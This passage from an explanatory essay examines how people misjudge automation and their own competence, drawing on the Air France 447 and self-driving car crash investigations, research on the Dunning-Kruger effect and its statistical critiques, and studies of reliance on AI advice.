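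An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. A little after ten past two, ice crystals probably blocked them. Events then moved quickly:

1. **2:10:05.** The autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying took control and pulled the nose up, and the stall warning sounded briefly.
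2. **2:10:16.** The other pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". Within ten seconds of taking over, the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute.
3. **About 2:10:27.** The other pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.
4. **2:10:36.** The left-hand speed display became correct again. It showed 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before the climb.
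5. **2:10:51.** The stall warning began again and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.
6. **About 2:11:42.** The captain returned. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was now falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
7. **2:14:28.** The aircraft hit the sea with its nose still raised 16 degrees.

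A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's computers use sets of rules, known as control laws, to turn sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, they prevent a stall whatever the pilot does with the stick. When the measured speeds became inconsistent, the system changed to a version of alternate law that did not protect the aircraft from stalling.

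The stall warning stopped because of another rule. Below a measured 60 knots, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and without valid readings it could not sound the warning. The designers had not expected an airliner to fly that slowly. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right action, the speed readings rose, the angle-of-attack readings became valid and the warning returned. The BEA found that at least twice he responded to the returning warning by pulling the nose up again, which was the wrong action but made the warning stop.

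### What the crew could see

The pilots had a good deal of correct information, and the recordings give some idea of what they made of it.

| Sign | The crew's response |
|---|---|
| The speed displays fell suddenly | Both pilots mentioned the bad speeds. Neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed |
| The altitude was rising | The pilot not flying pointed it out and asked for a descent. His colleague agreed but kept climbing |
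| Messages reported the change of control law | The pilot not flying read them aloud. The pilot flying may not have taken them in |
| The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds | Neither pilot mentioned it |
| The airframe shook, as it does near a stall | Neither pilot mentioned it |

The crew lacked some of the most useful information. The cockpit had no display of angle of attack, and the markings that normally show the lowest safe speed had disappeared, so nothing on the screens confirmed the spoken stall warning. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed but displayed no message about it. The crew saw a list of consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, and had to work back to the cause. Neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his sidestick.

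Other signs were misleading. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, and pilots had learned to associate shaking with flying too fast as well as with stalling, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The pilot flying said, "I have the impression we have speed", then cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may well have believed they were going dangerously fast. The BEA was cautious about this explanation because he had also applied full thrust, which is a response to a stall rather than an overspeed.

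In Endsley's terms, the crew's perception was incomplete, but their larger failure was in comprehension. They knew that the speed readings were unreliable and that they had lost control of the aircraft, but they never concluded that it had stalled. They also failed at projection in the first minute, when they did not foresee that such a steep climb in thin air would use up their speed. The BEA thought that better training in how aircraft behave at high altitude could have helped them foresee this.

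### Where the modes came in

Mode confusion probably made this worse. If the pilot flying did not realise what alternate law meant, he may have still believed that the aircraft could not stall, and a stall warning would then have made no sense to him. The other pilot had read the mode change aloud, so this would be a case of knowing a mode's name without using what it implied.

The autopilot and autothrust stay off after a disconnection until a pilot switches them on again. The flight director's guidance bars, however, vanished when the speeds became unreliable and came back by themselves whenever the data seemed good enough. Before the failure, the bars had guided the pilots to hold the cruising altitude. When the bars returned at 2:10:26, they were in vertical speed mode with a target climb of 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. The target later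 changed to a climb of 1,400 feet a minute.

This was an indirect mode transition of the kind on Leveson's list. The annunciator showed the new mode, but the crew never called it out. The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow the bars, perhaps believing that they would keep him at his cruising altitude, when they indicated a nose-up input during a stall. The investigators had to calculate the position of the bars because the recorders did not store it, and they could only infer his reasons for following them. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, the crew would have switched the flight directors off.

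### How far the case fits

Air France 447 is often used as an example of the out-of-the-loop problem, and it fits in some respects. The autopilot had been flying uneventfully for hours when it disconnected, leaving the co-pilots to fly by hand near the aircraft's maximum altitude, in cloud and at night. Neither had practised manual flying at high altitude. Their stall training had taken place at low altitude, and they had known the warning was coming.

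It fits less well in other respects. The co-pilots were alert and had been discussing the weather and the turbulence ahead, and the aircraft was under control until one of them took over. They noticed the disconnection at once and identified the loss of speed information within about eleven seconds, so reduced vigilance was not the main problem. The BEA put more weight on surprise, emotional strain, poor coordination and the confusing mass of warnings.

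The captain was more plainly out of the loop. When he came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was near its old altitude and falling fast, with its nose up and its engines at high power. The stall warning stopped and started. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had not seen the climb, which would have explained the aircraft's state, and he had no time to ask about it.

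Comparing the flight with others helps to separate the crew's failings from those of the system around them. The BEA studied 17 similar losses of speed information. Those crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure either, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. The BEA concluded that other crews might well ignore the first brief warning too. It could not fully explain why the pilot flying kept pulling the nose up. Most crews in this position will misunderstand what has happened for a while, and they usually survive because they keep the aircraft flying roughly as it was.

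### Tempe, 2018

A driver may have only seconds to recover from a misunderstanding, while airline pilots usually have longer. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian. Uber's test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake.

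The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. It calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to prevent the car from reacting violently to false alarms. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel almost at the moment of collision and braked afterwards.

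Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

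The NTSB also asked why the operator had stopped watching the road. The car usually drove without trouble, which makes monitoring harder. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, so there was no colleague who might have noticed the operator's phone. A camera faced the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings. The board listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

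Feedback was also poor. For more than four seconds, the system could not consistently classify an object ahead, and it gave the operator no sign of this. A human driver unsure about a shape in the road would probably have slowed down, and a passenger would have felt it. Vasquez was not looking, so the car's steady speed indicated to her that nothing was wrong.

### Driver assistance on public roads

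Owners of ordinary cars with driver assistance have no training as test operators and no employer checking on them. In an early case, in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the steering wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes. The lorry should have been visible for at least ten seconds. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for inattention due to "overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Tesla's design had let him stay disengaged for so long.

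In March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane at a motorway junction in Mountain View, California, and sped up into a concrete barrier. The driver, who had been playing a game on his phone, did not brake or steer, and he died. The NTSB again found distraction and over-reliance and criticised the car's weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention.

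In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation that had reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 59 of the crashes NHTSA examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. Most of the drivers braked or steered too late or not at all. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a part.

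NHTSA attributed the inattention partly to Autopilot itself. The agency found that the system did little to keep drivers engaged relative to how much of the driving it would do, and called Tesla an industry outlier for this reason. The name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to expect more than the system could do. The system also resisted drivers' attempts to steer alongside it and could switch off when they tried, which discouraged them from taking part in the driving.

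These findings show that drivers using Autopilot often failed to respond to obvious hazards. They do not show that such drivers crash more often than others, because the agency reviewed only crashes and had no comparable figure for the same drivers on the same roads without Autopilot. Distracted drivers also crash in cars without automation. Experiments with partial automation are also inconclusive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) described the earlier literature as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road markedly more with the automation on, and some found that workload was about the same as in manual driving.

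Hands-free systems are meant to deal with drivers who look away. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways while a camera checks that their eyes are on the road. In February and March 2024, Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in all. NHTSA reported in January 2025 that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects ahead when the car is travelling at 62 miles an hour or more, to prevent false braking.

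A driver who does not know about that limit could watch the road continuously, see a stopped car and wait for the system to brake. The camera would detect no inattention, because the driver's eyes would be on the road. The error would be one of comprehension, and also a case of mode confusion.

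## The Dunning-Kruger effect and the dispute over its cause

A driver who does not know that a braking system ignores stationary cars at high speed may also not realise that there is more to learn about it. Researchers studying the Dunning-Kruger effect ask whether the people with the most to learn are the least likely to realise it. They have found many times that the least skilled people overestimate their performance the most. The term "Dunning-Kruger effect" refers both to this finding and to the disputed explanation that lack of skill causes the overestimation.

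### The four studies of 1999

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning reported four studies of Cornell University students. In each study, students took a test and then estimated their percentile, the share of their fellow students they had outscored. In three, they also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

For the humour test, students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The other tests had definite right answers. One used logical reasoning questions from a guide to the American law school admission test, and another used questions on English grammar. The last had ten card puzzles, in which students had to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other".

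The table shows the results for the bottom quarter of students on each test.

| Test | Students in the study | Actual percentile | Percentile they gave their ability | Percentile they gave their test result | Right answers, guessed and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th | 58th | Not asked | Not asked |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12th | 68th | 62nd | 14.2 and 9.6 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 61st | 12.9 and 9.2 of 20 |
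| Card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 55th | 53rd | 5.5 and 0.3 of 10 |

Across the four studies, participants in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Those in the top quarter underestimated themselves. In logical reasoning, for example, they scored at the 86th percentile but put their result at the 68th.

To look for the cause, Kruger and Dunning invited the top and bottom quarters back some weeks after the grammar test to mark five other students' papers. The top students' marks agreed much better with the true scores (an average correlation of 0.66, against 0.37 for the bottom students). After seeing how others had done, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students did not lower theirs. Kruger and Dunning concluded that the best students had mainly misjudged how well other people did, while the weakest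 had mainly misjudged their own performance.

After the card puzzles, a random half of the students spent about ten minutes learning how to test such rules, while the rest did something unrelated. All of them then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, while untrained students marked only 3.5 accurately. The trained students also lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, close to their actual score, and their estimated percentile from the 51st to the 32nd, still too high. The untrained students raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3.

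### The dual burden

Kruger and Dunning explained these results by what they called a dual burden. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In a domain such as grammar, a person needs to know the rules to give a right answer.
2. A person needs the same knowledge to tell whether an answer is right.
3. People who lack the knowledge therefore make more mistakes and are also worse at noticing them.
4. People usually choose the answer that seems best to them, so if they cannot see what is wrong with it, they will think it is right.
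5. The least skilled therefore overestimate their performance most.

On this account, the weakest students lack metacognition, the ability to judge how well one is thinking or performing. Experience may not correct their self-assessments, because people rarely criticise each other frankly and because failure can have many causes besides a lack of skill.

The second premise does not hold in every domain. A basketball coach may understand the game thoroughly and be unable to dunk, and a bad golfer can see where the ball has gone. People also overestimate themselves only if they know enough to produce an answer that seems plausible, so those who know no Slovenian rarely overestimate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. By this reasoning, the effect should apply more to knowing what an autopilot mode does, which resembles grammar, than to landing an aircraft by hand, which is closer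 to golf.

The 1999 results mostly contradict the popular version of the effect, in which novices are more confident than experts. Confidence generally rose with skill, but much less steeply than actual performance did. On the card puzzles, the bottom quarter of participants placed their results at the 53rd percentile and the top quarter at the 79th. In grammar, the estimates were the 61st and 70th percentiles. The logical reasoning study came closest to the popular version, with the bottom quarter guessing that they had 14.2 answers right and the top quarter guessing 14.0.

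*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real* (McGill University, 2021) quotes Dunning as saying that the effect applies to everyone, not just stupid people, since everyone is bad at something: "The effect is about us, not them." He also thought it had more to do with being misinformed than uninformed. Most people know that they do not know the boiling point of mercury, but someone who believes that Glasgow is the capital of Scotland will give that answer with confidence.

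### One rule for everyone

Joachim Krueger (a different person from Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller argued that the pattern could arise even if the unskilled had no special difficulty in judging themselves. Suppose that everyone, whatever their skill, estimates their standing by the same rule:

estimated percentile = 65 + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50)

An exactly average person guesses 65, and ten points of real standing move the guess by only two.

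| Quarter | True percentile (mean) | Estimated percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 57.5 | 45 too high |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | 25 too high |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | 5 too high |
| Top | 87.5 | 72.5 | 15 too low |

These figures look much like Kruger and Dunning's. People in the bottom quarter overestimate themselves by 45 points, although they follow the same rule as everyone else.

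The small multiplier, 0.2, produces regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't*, gives the example of depression drug trials. Patients in these trials tend to improve even on a placebo, partly because people who are unusually unwell when selected are likely to be somewhat better later, whatever they take. Replacing 65 with 50 in the worked example shows the effect of regression alone. The bottom quarter then guesses 42.5, which is 30 points too high, and the top quarter guesses 57.5, which is 30 points too low.

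The 65 represents the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to think they are above average. This effect adds 15 points to everyone's guess, which increases the bottom quarter's error from 30 points to 45 and reduces the top quarter's from 30 to 15.

Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. In 1999 they accepted that regression was inevitable but argued that it could not explain why the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's. Regression alone cannot explain this asymmetry, but regression combined with the better-than-average effect can. If the average person guesses 68, the errors are 48 points for the bottom quarter and 12 for the top. In their replication, *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), Krueger and Mueller found that the asymmetry disappeared when they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average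 effect. They also tested several factors that might have linked low skill to inflated estimates and found no evidence that any of them did.

The better-than-average effect also depends on the task. Moore and Healy distinguished overestimating one's score from overestimating one's rank. They found that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but think they did better. If a test is so hard that the average person guesses the 35th percentile, the rule gives guesses of 27.5 for the bottom quarter and 42.5 for the top. The top quarter's guesses are then 45 points too low, so the best performers judge their rank least accurately.

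Edward Nuhfer and colleagues made a related point with simulated data. In Fortune (2023), one of them described how random numbers could reproduce the graph. If self-estimates are unrelated to scores, their average will be about the same in every quarter, so the lowest scorers will seem to overestimate themselves and the highest to underestimate themselves. The graph alone is therefore not evidence of a dual burden. The team's data on individuals are more informative than the simulation, which does not show how real people make their estimates. The same researcher wrote in Social Science Space that nearly 80 per cent of unskilled students judged their ability fairly well and 3.9 per cent clearly underestimated it, which leaves about one in six who clearly overestimated it.

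The overestimates are real even if these objections are right. A student at the 12th percentile who believes they are at the 57th is wrong, whatever the cause, and may take on work they cannot do. But the worked example undermines the inference that unskilled people make this error because they have a special lack of insight. To support the dual burden, researchers have to show that weak performers judge their own work less accurately than strong performers do, and by more than they would if everyone used the same rule.

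### Luck in the scores

Luck also affects test scores. Suppose a student averages 10 out of 20, knows this, and always estimates 10. On an unlucky day the student scores 7, lands in the bottom group and seems to have overestimated by three. On a lucky day the same student scores 13, lands in the top group and seems to have underestimated by three. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping", because researchers use the same score both to rank people by ability and to work out how wrong their estimates are.

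A second measure of skill helps separate skill from luck, because bad luck on one test will not usually carry over to another. In *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* (2022), Feld, Sauermann and de Grip asked economics students to predict an exam grade and used the students' average grades in other courses as the second measure. The less skilled were still more overconfident, but the relationship was significantly weaker than an uncorrected analysis suggested. In 2008, a team that included Kruger and Dunning had also corrected for unreliable scores. That team still considered the dual burden the best explanation, according to *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021).

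Correcting for luck addresses only half of the statistical objection. The worked example uses true percentiles, which luck does not affect, and the bottom quarter still overestimates itself most. The result of Feld and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the finding is more than a product of noisy tests, but it is compatible with everyone having equally limited insight.

A recent reanalysis by Chris Dawson and David de Meza reached the opposite result. Using data from thousands of participants in large replications, they allowed for randomness in both scores and predictions, and found that the most able people tended to be the most overconfident, according to the University of Bath. This agrees with their theory of why overconfidence evolved. *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (Dawson and de Meza, 2026) argues that confidence is a credible signal of ability, because able people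 lose less from the bad decisions it leads to and gain more when others recognise their ability.

Overconfidence, measured as a person's estimate minus their true skill, can rise with skill only if estimates rise by more than one point for each extra point of skill. In the 1999 grammar study, the top quarter scored 7.2 points higher than the bottom quarter but estimated their scores only 4.0 points higher. For overconfidence to have risen with skill in that study, luck would have to account for more than 3.2 points of the difference in scores. Feld and colleagues also corrected for luck and found the unskilled more overconfident, so the direction of the relationship may depend on the test or on the method of correction.

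### Judging one's own answers

Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed a more direct test in 2020. If people with little ability have less insight into it, their self-estimates should be more scattered than those of able people, and the graph of estimates against ability should be a curve that is flatter at the bottom. A common rule like the one in the worked example predicts a straight line with equal scatter along it. Gignac and Zajenkowski compared the self-assessed and measured intelligence of 929 members of the public and found that people's errors were about equally large at every level. They concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) argues that the equal scatter probably resulted from how the pair had recoded participants' self-assessments.

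Jansen and colleagues looked for the curve in much larger samples. They first described how a reasonable person might estimate their own score. Such a person starts with a belief about their ability, judges after each question whether they got it right, and combines the two. Their judgement of a single answer is wrong with probability ε, which is 0 for someone who always knows and 0.5 for someone who might as well toss a coin:

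P(believes the answer is right) = (1 − ε) × P(answer is right) + ε × P(answer is wrong)

The closer ε is to 0.5, the less a person learns from taking the test about how well they did, and the more they should rely on what they believed beforehand. Someone who usually does fairly well and cannot tell how this test went should guess that they did fairly well again. If they did badly, they will overestimate their score even though their reasoning was sound. This gives a psychological reason for the small multiplier in the worked example.

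Jansen and colleagues then compared two versions of the model. In one, ε was the same for everybody. In the other, which represents the dual burden, it fell as the score rose:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)

They repeated two of the 1999 studies online, with questions as close to the originals as they could obtain. The grammar study had 3,515 usable participants and the logical reasoning study had 3,543. In both studies, the version with a varying ε fitted the data significantly better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. This is some of the best evidence for the dual burden, because the rival version already allowed for sensible guessing and for optimism or pessimism about one's ability. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) later gave the logical reasoning questions to people using ChatGPT, in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in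 Human-AI Interaction*.

The estimated difference in insight is modest, however. For logical reasoning, the best fit (ε₀ = 0.5, α = 0.15) implies that a person with every answer wrong would judge their answers no better than chance, while a person with every answer right would still misjudge 35 per cent of them. For grammar, the corresponding error rates were 45 and 35 per cent. When Jansen and colleagues grouped the participants into quarters, as earlier researchers had done, the two versions of the model gave nearly the same graph. The dual burden seems to add something to the pattern, but the same rule for everyone can produce most of it. Jansen and colleagues also had to infer ε from people's guesses about their total scores, because participants did not judge each answer separately.

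McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, measured metacognition more directly, using visual reasoning puzzles. They distinguished two quantities that tend to be conflated in the dual-burden argument. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *Metacognitive efficiency* is that sensitivity relative to the person's skill at the task. A person who has no idea how to solve a puzzle has little information for judging their answer, but may be using that information as well as anyone could.

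Poor performers had lower sensitivity, which agrees with Jansen and colleagues, but their efficiency was no worse than that of good performers. They were also less confident. The researchers found that the scores themselves accounted for nearly all of the classic pattern and that the differences in metacognition did not cause it. They concluded that their results refuted the dual-burden account.

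Kruger and Dunning's defenders can reply that the original argument needed only the difference in sensitivity, because it held that weak performers could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. This reply addresses the finding on efficiency but not the finding that differences in metacognition left the pattern unchanged. The second finding is a more serious problem for the explanation, although it comes from only one kind of puzzle.

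The training study from 1999 remains the best experimental support for the second premise. Regression cannot explain why students who had learned the rule marked their own papers so much better than those who had not. But the card puzzles were an extreme case, since the students in the bottom quarter got almost everything wrong and those in the top quarter got everything right. A single misunderstanding could make every answer wrong, and ten minutes of instruction could remove it. Few real skills are like that, so the study shows that people can miss their mistakes through ignorance, but not how much of the usual pattern this explains.

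In The Psychologist, Dunning replied that his critics confused the effect with one way of measuring it. He pointed to studies that do not rely on ranking people by score. In one, 95 medical students learned resuscitation and 36 failed the test, most without realising it. But if nearly everyone in a class expects to pass, those who fail will be wrong and those who pass will be right, even if none of them can judge their own performance. To show that the students who failed had a special lack of insight, researchers would also have to show that those who passed could tell a good attempt from a bad one.

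Newer work suggests the answer may depend on the subject people know little about. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien, 2026) reports a study in which 383 students took a 20-question English test and judged each of their answers. Low performers were highly confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones, which the researchers took as support for the dual burden. By contrast, *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people who knew little about politics generally admitted it.

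Dunning's distinction between being misinformed and being uninformed may reconcile these results. A student who has learned a wrong grammar rule can apply it and feel that the answer is correct. A person who has never followed politics, or who cannot find the pattern in a visual puzzle, is more likely to notice that they have no answer. No study described here was designed to compare the two kinds of ignorance, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, the dual burden should be strongest among people who have a definite but wrong idea of how something works.

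### The beginner's bubble

People can also misjudge themselves because their confidence grows faster than their skill. Sanchez and Dunning called this the beginner's bubble in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018). In four studies, they gave people an unfamiliar task with uncertain clues, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms, and tracked their confidence and accuracy as they learned.

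The beginners were not overconfident at the start. After only a few cases, they formed bold theories about which symptoms mattered, and their confidence rose well above their accuracy. Later cases contradicted some of those theories. Their confidence then levelled off while their accuracy kept improving slowly, but later their confidence began to rise again.

The beginner's bubble is closer to the popular idea of the overconfident novice, but the most overconfident people in these studies had some experience, and complete novices were fairly modest. It also differs from the Dunning-Kruger effect because it concerns how one person's confidence changes with practice, whereas the 1999 studies compared people of different skill at one time. Either could exist without the other. For example, everyone in a class might go through the same bubble at the same time, with no difference in insight between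 the best and worst students.

Because the laboratory studies tracked learning as it happened, regression to the mean is a less obvious explanation for the surge in confidence. However, the tasks were artificial and short. Sanchez and Dunning looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory in two studies of financial literacy. Self-ratings rose sharply among young adults, levelled off, and rose again late in life, while actual knowledge increased slowly and steadily with age. The studies compared people of different ages, so some of the difference may come from generation rather than from what each person had learned.

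## Misjudging one's own competence when using automated tools

The students in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 study worked unaided, so they could misjudge only their own performance. A person working with an automated tool can overrate their skill at the task, their knowledge of the tool, or the result they and the tool achieve together. Each misjudgment tends to lead to different errors.

Suppose a doctor reads 70 per cent of X-rays correctly, and a program reads 80 per cent correctly but does badly on children's X-rays. A doctor who believes they read 90 per cent correctly will overrule the program too often, which is under-reliance. A doctor who knows their own limits but wrongly thinks they understand the program may accept its mistakes on children's X-rays, which is over-reliance. A doctor who believes that they and the program together are right 95 per cent of the time may see no need to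 ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Overrating one's knowledge of a tool does not always lead to over-reliance, since a doctor who is wrongly sure that a program is useless will ignore it. A doctor who overrates both their own skill and the program may follow its advice about as often as they should, because the two mistakes can cancel out. Researchers therefore cannot tell what people believe about themselves just from how often they follow advice.

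### Overrating one's own skill

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people who overrate themselves ignore good advice from an AI system. They recruited 314 people online and analysed the 249 who passed all the attention checks. Participants answered multiple-choice logic questions. In one, a doctor argues that a country must have few ulcers because its doctors prescribe little ulcer medicine, and participants chose which of four statements most strengthened the argument. After answering, they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision. The researchers set the AI to be right on four of every six questions.

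After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right, counting any answers they had changed. The researchers found that 101 people had overestimated.

| Average on the first six questions | Overestimated | Accurate | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 45% | 61% | 72% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 32% | 53% | 50% |
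| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 27% | 41% | 67% |

The overestimators followed the AI less often than the others and scored lower, as He and colleagues had predicted. Accepting every answer the AI gave would have raised their score to 67 per cent. But the last row of the table fits poorly with the explanation that they trusted their own judgement too much. Such people should keep their right answers when the AI is wrong, and the overestimators did this least often. That result rests on few cases, because each participant saw only two wrong answers from the AI. If the result holds, the overestimators were worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply ignoring advice.

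A more serious problem is that under-reliance could have produced the overestimates. Suppose two participants would each get two questions right alone, and both guess at the end that they got four. One accepts all the AI's answers and scores four, so the guess is accurate. The other rejects them all and scores two, so He and colleagues would count this person as an overestimator, even though the two made the same guess and differed only in whether they took the advice. This resembles the "double dipping" in earlier Dunning-Kruger studies, because the same score is used to measure both how well people used the AI and how wrong they were about themselves.

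He and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Schaffer and colleagues that avoids this problem. Participants played a game with an intelligent assistant and rated their familiarity with the subject, so a low score could not by itself make someone an overestimator. Those who considered themselves very familiar with the subject relied on the assistant less, although they said they trusted it more. However, they may really have known the subject well, which would be a good reason to rely less on advice.

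### A tutorial with mixed results

He and colleagues then tried to correct people's self-assessments. About half the participants received a tutorial of four more questions, two of which the AI got wrong. The tutorial showed them the right answers and, when they had made a mistake, explained why their choice was wrong. The rest answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six more questions with the AI's help.

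Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and taken the tutorial, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated their score went from 46 to 51 per cent of answers right, a change that was not statistically significant. Those who had underestimated it dropped from 73 to 55 per cent. He and colleagues suggested that the tutorial had shown the underestimators that they were better than they thought and that the AI made mistakes, so they began to trust themselves too much.

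Yet the underestimators followed the AI about as often after the tutorial as before, switching to its answer in 48 per cent of disagreements compared with 47 per cent. They were now switching at the wrong times, which a general loss of trust in the AI does not explain.

Regression to the mean could explain both changes, since people who score higher than they expected have often been lucky, and those who score lower, unlucky. After the tutorial, both groups scored fairly close to the overall average of 57 per cent. To rule this out, the researchers needed to compare similar people with and without the tutorial. When they compared everyone on the last six questions, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy. They thought its benefits and harms had cancelled out, but a tutorial that neither helped nor harmed anyone would give the same result.

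### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people's background in AI affects their willingness to follow it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, those who knew a little to trust it too much, and those who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount.

Their experiment involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Respondents decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they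 described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

The researchers measured AI background by combining scores for familiarity, experience and knowledge. Familiarity covered where respondents had heard about AI, and experience covered programming and the use of AI applications. Knowledge came from two quiz questions, which were so hard that only 25 people got full marks on both. The table shows how often the researchers' statistical model predicted that people would switch after getting advice from the AI.

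| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The simple averages also rose and then fell. The 16 per cent figure for people with the most background is less certain than the peak, because few respondents were near the top of the scale. On a combined index from 0 to 1, the average was 0.23 and three-quarters of people scored below about 0.31.

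Horowitz and Kahn called this curve a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. To justify the label, they would have to show that people in the middle followed bad advice and did so because they overrated their knowledge, but the experiment shows neither.

The main analysis counts every change of answer equally, whether someone corrects a mistake with the AI's help or abandons a right answer. A higher rate of switching therefore shows that the AI had more influence, but not that people relied on it too much. Only an appendix figure separates the two kinds of switch, and it divides people by how well they had done in practice. Among those who had done badly, the share of switches that were improvements rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. This suggests that people with more background were better at recognising good advice and that those with the least used the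 advice worst, whereas the theory predicts the worst over-reliance among people with a moderate amount.

Horowitz and Kahn also did not compare how much people thought they knew about AI with how much they actually knew. Someone who has often heard about AI on the news may still be modest about how well they understand it. The curve resembles the beginner's bubble, but Sanchez and Dunning measured confidence directly. People in the middle of the curve may also have been more willing to take advice from anyone. The curves cover only the rounds with AI advice, so they cannot rule this out.

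People who identified all five practice aircraft correctly later switched their answers after 18 per cent of the AI's recommendations, while those who got none right switched after more than 25 per cent. This fits the idea that confidence in one's own skill reduces reliance on advice. But respondents had just received feedback on their performance, so the confident ones had good reason to be, and the result does not show what happens when people overrate themselves.

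### Drivers who are sure of their cars

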